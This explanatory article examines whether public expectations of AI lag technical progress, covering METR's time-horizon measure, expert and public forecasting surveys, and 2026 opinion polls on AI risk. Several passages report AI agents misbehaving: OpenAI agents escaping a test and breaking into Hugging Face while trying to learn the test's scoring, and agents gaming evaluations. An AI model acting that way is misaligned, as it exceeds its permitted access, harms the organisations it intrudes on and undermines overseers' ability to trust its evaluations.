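# Why public expectations of AI lag behind technical progress, and what fiction and film have to do with it

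## What does it mean to say that public expectations lag behind AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or answering questions. Public expectations of AI are the beliefs that people outside the field hold about what it can do, what it will soon do, and whether it endangers them. Many who follow the research say that most people's beliefs lag behind what the best systems can do or are likely to do soon. They often add that the public treats the dangers as remote, and they partly blame decades of novels and films about rebellious machines. Others reply that the public has good reason to discount what AI companies say about their own products.

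### The basic terms

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. The label moves on quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and is nowhere near the frontier now. In late 2026 the leaders include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which top an index of general capability kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

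An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. Much of the difference between an agent and a chatbot lies outside the model. Engineers wrap the model in a "scaffold", a program that gives it tools and passes the result of each action back to it until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Someone who has only asked a chatbot questions may never have seen an agent at work.

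Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ a good deal, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little without the definition the forecaster used.

"Danger from AI" is just as loose. It can mean misuse, where the system works as intended but someone uses it to do harm, such as a fraudster who clones a voice or a group that wants help with a weapon. It can also mean loss of control, where a system pursues something its makers did not want and they cannot reliably stop it. A small-scale precedent came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites that attack as an example of the models' tendency to put a high test score above their designers' wishes. The most extreme danger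 is extinction risk, the possibility that AI could lead to the end of humanity, and people have argued that this could happen through misuse as well as loss of control.

Some warnings about AI now concern the very near future. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, told an audience in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls that timing an outlier. Most people who fear such outcomes expect them, if at all, in a few years.

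### Four kinds of expectation

Surveys of public expectations can measure at least four different things. Knowledge is how well people understand what AI can do today. Forecasts are what they think it will do, and by when. Worry is how much the prospect of harm troubles them when a pollster raises it. Priority, or salience, is where AI ranks among their other concerns and whether they would bring it up unprompted.

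The same person can lag in some of these ways and not in others. Denise, an invented example, keeps the books for a building firm in Leeds. She uses a free chatbot to tidy her emails and thinks the technology can do little more than that, so her knowledge is years out of date. Yet she also expects computers to have every office job by next Christmas, which is much sooner than the measurements below support. Asked whether AI could harm people, she says she is very concerned, because a cloned voice nearly talked her mother out of her savings. Asked to name the most important problems facing the country, she says rents and hospital waiting times. A newspaper could present her as complacent or alarmist, depending on which of her answers it printed.

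The four also differ in whether researchers can check them against facts. Researchers can compare what the public knows with what AI systems do today. They can score a forecast once its date arrives, but until then they can only compare it with other forecasts. Worry and priority have no correct level to check against. Saying that the public worries too little assumes a view of how large the danger is, and specialists disagree about that.

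### A yardstick: METR's time horizon

Saying that public expectations lag behind AI requires a measure of AI progress. People in the field most often use one from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that METR's best-known chart has become an obsession for AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

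*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure behind the chart, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model runs, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

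METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs where the agent gamed the scoring.

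The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the human time for a task and h the model's 50% horizon, one can write such a curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and β sets how steeply it drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If you insist on 80% success instead, the horizon shrinks to h divided by 4^(1/β), which can be a very large cut. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, it shrinks from about 12 hours to about 70 minutes, in the values from METR's data file that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists.

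The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series in round numbers:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
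|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

That is a 180-fold rise in just under three years. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have picked up since 2024.

The same set of tasks is also an example of a benchmark becoming saturated. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could manage only tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds and failed nearly all of the harder ones. METR later enlarged the set, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger version as nearly saturated.

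METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. To place a model on the scale, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes. The set has few very long tasks, and their human times are more often guesses, as the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. METR posted the warning in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, a still stronger Anthropic model.

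On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Most accounts of the headline figure are second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is best treated as approximate.

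Models did poorly on some of the new tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

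METR's time horizon is a real but narrow measure. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project, and it says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

### The claim and the reply

The complaint that people are slow to notice AI progress is easiest to find in writing about specialists. On 5 November 2026 METR released the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was moving roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because AI models were doing part of the research. Many observers brought their forecasts forward. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he was surprised "that so many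 found this surprising", and that anyone making a large revision now had been mistaken earlier. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the building of better AI.) He thinks that if the process runs that fast, it would probably kill everyone. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* he asked those who had just changed their minds whether they had been paying attention.

Cotra makes the same complaint about her own forecasts. In January 2026, her median guess was that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

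If people who measure AI for a living underestimate it, one might infer that people who know it through a free chatbot and the evening news underestimate it more. This inference has some support, since companies hold unreleased models more powerful than those on sale, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, and outsiders therefore cannot see the actual frontier. But Cotra's estimate was too low because she extended a trend line too cautiously, while someone like Denise has no trend line and could guess too high or too low. Only surveys of the public can show which error is more common.

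The rival view starts from the AI industry's habit of overselling. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown announced that $20 a month now bought a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Mowshowitz, who is not considered an AI sceptic, reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback was negative and that the model has great trouble working out what its user wants. Hong reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Outsiders also cannot easily check the more dramatic claims. For example, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November report, saying it was proprietary.

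Several critics dispute the measure itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar, that reliability is the main weakness of these systems, and that the chart covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased, and sees the chart's fame as a sign that experts readily accept flawed research that fits what they already believe. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, counts himself among those who regard AI as a "normal technology" and prefer market indicators to the views of people who work in the industry. On this view, the public's indifference may be sound judgment.

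In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that on real work, the models reach 80% success only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give estimates 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

That is a large discrepancy, though part of the gap between nine minutes and a working week comes from comparing 80% success with 50%. OpenAI's data show agents completing longer tasks at a success rate closer to 50%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of that length without human help, up from 23% in March. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and work that looks finished can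 still contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. Still, they suggest that someone who believes AI can never get through an afternoon of skilled work alone is behind even on the data that sceptics prefer, while someone who doubts that it can replace a colleague for a week is not obviously behind.

Those who believe in the lag have proposed several causes. Fiction and film may have taught people to picture the danger as a robot uprising and overlook less cinematic dangers, or those stories may make sober warnings sound like fiction. People tend to underestimate quantities that keep doubling (exponential growth bias). They judge how likely a thing is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and no one can remember an AI catastrophe. They worry less about events that seem far off or likely to happen to somebody else. They also tend to stop counting an ability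 as intelligence once a machine has it (the AI effect). Everyday use of AI products may lower people's estimates of AI's abilities when a chatbot makes a silly mistake, or raise them when its fluency leads people to credit it with more understanding than it has.

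## Do people underestimate how fast AI is improving?

Whether people underestimate AI progress depends largely on what they are asked. The public tends to give later dates than specialists for when AI will be able to do a specific piece of work, but much earlier dates than most specialists would for AGI when researchers leave the term undefined. Specialists have also been too cautious about several recent advances.

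### What the public and specialists forecast

The best comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly series of forecasting surveys. According to *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), it collects predictions from computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy experts and superforecasters (people who have forecast accurately in scored tournaments). Members of the public answer the same questions.

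*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a panel of 339 experts, though not all of them answer every time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in August and September 2025. More than half of those experts were economists or think-tank staff, so "expert" here often means someone who studies AI's effects rather than building it.

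The public group is not typical either. Most of its members had taken part in earlier research and are especially engaged. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but that may not be enough. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a different survey, which put the same questions to 1,099 US adults from nationally representative panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and demographic differences did not reliably explain the gap. In the Prolific sample, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the representative sample. LEAP's public group may likewise know more about AI than most people.

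LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel made two forecasts about METR's time horizon, using the stricter 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
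| Year a model reaches 80% success on 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The three groups forecast almost the same horizon for the end of 2026. But they disagree by up to nine years about when it will reach eight hours, which is less than three times their 2026 figure.

Some arithmetic shows how odd this is. If a horizon grows from H₀ to H in t months, its doubling time is

d = t / log₂(H/H₀)

When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours and 8.4 months of the year remained, so the public's forecast of 3 hours implies a doubling time of 8.4 months. The experts' forecast implies 7.1 months and the superforecasters' 6.9. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings. If each group had assumed its own pace would continue, all three would have expected eight-hour tasks by about the end of 2027.

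None of them did, so all three groups seem to expect progress to slow. The superforecasters expect the least slowing. The experts' two answers imply that the horizon will take about three years to double after 2026, and the public's imply seven years or more. These are medians from separate questions, so they may not describe what any one person thinks, and there could be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the cost of training larger models. But if the doubling time went from eight months to seven years, progress would come close to a halt. It seems more likely that many respondents thought about the two questions separately and did not work out what one answer implied for the other.

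The near-term agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who learns that the current record is 1.5 hours can double it without knowing anything else about AI. All three medians were probably too low as well. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median for the whole year. Even if the 80% horizon then doubled only every seven months, the average pace of the 50% horizon between 2019 and early 2025, it would pass six hours by the end of December.

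The institute also asked the panel where AI would stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

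This is fairly direct evidence that the public is slow to revise its expectations. The public started with the lowest expectations and changed them least over nine months in which specialists revised theirs. However, the scale concerns AI's impact on society, not its abilities, and nobody can know who was right until 2040.

The public usually expects slower change than experts do, but not always. In an earlier wave, the institute asked when there would be three companies worth at least $10 billion each with no more than five full-time employees. The public's median forecast was the end of 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'. The differences are small, and the answer depends on investors as much as on AI.

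### Specialists have been too cautious as well

These comparisons use the specialists as a reference point, but the specialists' own forecasts are not always reliable. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's experts forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

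GPT-5.2 reached a 2030 forecast within weeks by solving five problems, but the set had only 15, according to a note beneath the institute's article. The four best models before it had each solved one, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number that any AI could solve from three to five. By that count, overall ability may have improved less than the jump in the score suggests.

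Earlier forecasts, though, also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and specialists in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the comprehension of long texts.

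A single missed forecast may be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, but several misses in the same direction are harder to explain that way. They suggest that part of the lag has a cause that training in the field does not remove. If specialists tend to expect too little progress and the public expects even less, the public is probably further from the truth on such questions.

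This applies to tests with clear right answers, where AI has improved quickly, and may not apply to how soon AI will transform a hospital or a law firm. Specialists also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each person's own uncertainty. On the programming problems, for example, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the experts' median.

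How far the public lags also depends on which specialists it is compared with. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the near-term superintelligence that leaders of AI companies were warning about. Readers who believe those leaders will think that most economists, policy researchers and university computer scientists are lagging too, while readers who distrust them will see the panel as a sensible correction to marketing.

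### The public's early dates for AGI

Other surveys seem to show the opposite of a lag. The Sentience Institute has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. It is mainly about how Americans regard AI as a possible moral being, but it also covers forecasts. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplement to the survey from May to July 2023, with a sample of 1,099 US adults weighted to match the census.

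*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports on a survey that asked people "how many years from now" the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be created, then asked the same about "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence". People could give a number, say that it already existed, or say that it would never happen. Excluding those who answered "never", the median was two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence.

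The survey's median forecast of two years put AGI in mid-2025. AGI had not arrived by then under the stricter definitions that specialists use, so at least half of those who named a date were too early. From this survey alone, one could reasonably conclude that the public's expectations are far ahead of the technology.

The figures are hard to interpret, however, because the researchers left all three terms undefined to see how people would respond to the words themselves. This is a fair way to study public attitudes, but it makes the answers difficult to check. A respondent who takes "artificial general intelligence" to mean a chatbot that can discuss any subject could correctly have said in 2023 that it already existed.

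Judging by the medians, respondents did not seem to use the terms as specialists do. Specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, but respondents expected one three years before the other. They also expected superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability, at the same time as AI that only equals people. Many were probably reacting to how advanced each phrase sounded.

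Leaving out "never" answers also makes the median date earlier. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 30 of whom answer "never", the reported median is the midpoint of the other 70, between the 35th and 36th earliest answers. The median of all 100 would fall between the 50th and 51st, and might well be ten years away instead of two. A survey with many sceptics can therefore produce a very early median.

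LEAP's eighth wave used a much more demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

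These dates also leave out "never", since they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The two surveys took place three years apart and defined AGI differently, so the gap between their results does not show that the public expects AGI decades before experts do. A system that satisfied most AIMS respondents could fail LEAP's test because it was poor at one profession or cost too much to run.

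In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal objects that an earlier LEAP question asked panelists how the panel would vote on AI progress rather than how likely that progress was. Someone certain that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous might expect 30% of the panel to call progress rapid, without believing that there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. The AGI question is better because it asks for the probability of a majority verdict, but it still depends on what the panel will agree to. If panelists expect their colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI exists, they will give a later date than they would for the technology itself.

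Wording can shift specialists' answers by decades too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at everything was either 23 or 92 years away, depending on how the question described it. If phrasing changes researchers' answers that much, other people are unlikely to answer consistently when a question uses an undefined acronym.

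The experts' date for AGI (2050) is 20 years after their date for eight-hour tasks (2030), possibly because many doubt that success on tests has much to do with replacing professionals. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes this point about two well-known forecasters. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 at the time of the exchange that Epoch describes. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI will take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think test results reflect progress towards human-level AI. Still, Epoch found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores.

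The question about eight-hour tasks is better evidence of whether the public lags, because everyone had to forecast the same measurable thing. The AIMS results do count against the cruder claim that ordinary people think advanced AI is far in the future. Most respondents who thought it would come at all expected it within a few years. In their 2026 report, Pauketat and colleagues still summarise the survey as showing that people expect general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years.

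### Pew's comparison, and what people know about present AI

The best-known comparison of public and expert opinion is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew asked both groups about the next 20 years:

| Expectation | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US | 56% | 17% |
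| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |

Experts and the public differ most on whether AI will do good. A person who expects AI to become extremely capable and take her job has every reason to say that its impact will be negative, so these gaps don't show that the public underrates what AI will be able to do. A headline about experts and the public being "far apart on AI" can easily obscure this distinction. The question about productivity is less clear, because a person might doubt the technology itself or only doubt that employers will use it well.

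The answers more closely related to capability are mixed. Adults are more likely than experts to expect fewer jobs overall, which does not suggest that they think AI is weak. Four in ten adults also believe AI will be able to think on its own within 20 years, which about half of the experts call unlikely. But far fewer adults than experts expect AI to replace truck drivers, and fewer expect it to replace lawyers. People may have a strong general sense that AI will take over work but be less clear about which work. The public was also generally more likely to be unsure, with 21% giving no view on truck drivers.

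LEAP's eighth wave included a similar question about AI's overall impact on the US over 20 years. Among its experts, 57.5% expected a positive impact, nearly the same share as among Pew's experts. Among the public, 42% did, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. Some of that difference may come from the wording, since a third of Pew's adults said the impact would be equally positive and negative. But the difference also fits the suspicion that LEAP's public group is unusual. If the wider public is less interested in AI and less hopeful about it than that group, its forecasts could be further from the experts' than LEAP's medians suggest.

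To find out what people know about current AI, researchers can ask whether they have heard of particular products, but this is a weak test because some respondents claim to recognise anything. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, Pauketat and colleagues therefore mixed three fictitious names, including a company called Talos Systems, with real ones such as OpenAI and GPT-4. Even an honest "yes" to GPT-4 shows only that someone knows the name, not whether they think it can write a working program.

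Experience is a slightly better guide. In the nationally representative AIMS sample from November and December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, 48% reported none of the listed experiences with robots or AI, and only 19% said they worked with AI or robotic devices. Some people who use AI every day in a search engine or a phone may not have thought of it as AI, and usage has probably grown since then. But at the end of 2024, a large part of the American public had little first-hand basis for judging what a chatbot could do, let alone an agent working through several hours of programming.

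## Do people regard danger from AI as remote?

Many Americans have little first-hand experience of AI, but most worry about it. In polls from September 2026, 63% of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. But in October only a third called extinction a high risk, and in the midterm elections on 3 November voters put the economy first.

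A danger can seem remote in different ways. People may think it unlikely, or likely but a long way off. They may expect it to hurt only others. Or they may take it seriously but have more pressing concerns. Pollsters have often asked how likely people think an AI disaster is and how much it worries them, but have rarely asked when they expect one.

### Worry before the summer of 2026

Fear that AI could end humanity was already common in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch. That year 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

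People also feared less drastic harms. Chapman University surveyed 1,221 US adults online from 7 to 21 April 2026 for its annual Survey of American Fears, as reported in Greek in Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Corrupt government officials ranked first, with 61.1% afraid or very afraid, followed by US involvement in another world war at 58%. AI harming the political process ranked third at 51.9%, about the same share as feared a loved one becoming seriously ill (51.8%). AI harming the economy ranked seventh at 49.7%.

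The researchers first asked specifically about AI in 2026, so its first appearance in the top ten that year, reported in the Greek headline, cannot show that fear of AI had grown.

By May, seven in ten Americans also opposed building an AI data centre (a large collection of computers that runs AI systems) in their area, and 48% strongly opposed it, according to Jones's Gallup report *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026).

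### The July break-in and the warnings

When OpenAI's agents escaped their test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

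In early September an Anthropic researcher publicly quit, saying that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as did Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company.

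Politicians did not split neatly along party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, also wanted the federal government to act, but Trump called the warnings a "hoax". At the end of September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

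### What Americans said that autumn

Politico and the polling firm Public First, among the first to ask about extinction after Amodei's essay, surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. In all, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters.

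CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would misuse the models, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a four-day online Reuters and Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

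Quinnipiac University Poll asked a more direct question in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. Asked how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Like the CBS respondents, they tended to fear people more than machines, with 52% more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% more concerned about autonomous agents doing so.

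In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked members of Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, a standing group of survey respondents, to rate several risks from the growth of AI. The Pulse of NH reports the share who saw a "high risk" of each:

| Possible consequence of AI's growth | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
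| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

A reader would conclude from Quinnipiac's headline alone that nearly three-quarters of Americans feared extinction, and from the ABC poll alone that a third did, but both figures can be right.

One reason is that people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Homeowners insure against fire without thinking their house will probably burn down. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% might be very concerned, since everyone she knows would die, and still not call the risk high. Quinnipiac also asked about a weaker claim than likely extinction. A threat to survival may not end in extinction, and "could potentially" means only that such a threat is possible.

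The headlines also draw the line in different places. Quinnipiac's 73% includes everyone who was "somewhat concerned", while the ABC figure leaves out anyone who rated the risk as less than high. The results are much closer if one separates the strong answers from the milder ones:

| Poll | Strong answers only | Including milder answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 38% very concerned | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
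| Politico/Public First | 37% almost certain or significant risk | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 33% high risk | – |

"Very concerned" and "high risk" do not mean the same thing, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. Still, a reasonable reading of all three polls is that roughly a third of Americans take extinction from AI very seriously and about another third have milder worries.

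Answers may also depend on the order of the questions and on which risks appear together. The ABC poll listed extinction alongside hacking and job losses, which are much easier to picture, and this could have made extinction seem unlikely by comparison.

The 17% who told Public First that the destruction of humanity was almost certain may not all believe it. Some people answer online surveys carelessly, and others pick the most extreme answer to show their disapproval. The Blaze reports that the same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17%, chose "almost certain", although Harris voters were much more likely to choose "significant" (26% against 17%). Careless answers could explain the equal shares, since they would be about equally common in both groups, but it is also possible that a sixth of each group really believes that destruction is almost certain.

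### Has worry grown?

Comparing different polls is a bad way to find out whether people regard danger from AI as remote. In September, 39% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said that AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. In the ABC poll a few weeks later, 57% said that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good. Both shares were probably higher in the ABC poll because almost everyone picked a side, while half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer. It is less likely that hostility and enthusiasm both surged in a month.

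Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are more informative:

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| Conservatives concerned about the same thing (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
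| Workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete (Gallup) | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

The Gallup figures come from Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), which gives the later figure and a seven-point rise in a year.

The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but it was only 3 points higher than in August. The September poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

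Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from its poll of 30 March. The break-in at Hugging Face, the resignation at Anthropic and the calls for a slowdown all happened between those two polls. Perhaps most people had already made up their minds, or perhaps the question missed a change in opinion, because someone could be alarmed by the break-in and still not expect it to affect her daily life.

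YouGov's figures show a large change, but only on one side of politics. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 they were 17 points less likely. The ABC poll shows a similar gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. If the public were simply responding to events, conservatives would probably have become more worried too. Many people probably followed politicians they trust, and Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have reassured some of his supporters. Some of the shift could also come from changes in who calls themselves liberal or conservative.

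The events of the summer cannot fully explain the autumn's high levels of worry, because people were already worried about AI before then. Quinnipiac's respondents were pessimistic in March, and Chapman's were afraid of AI in April. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. But YouGov's comparison has only two data points, three years apart, so liberals may have become more worried well before July.

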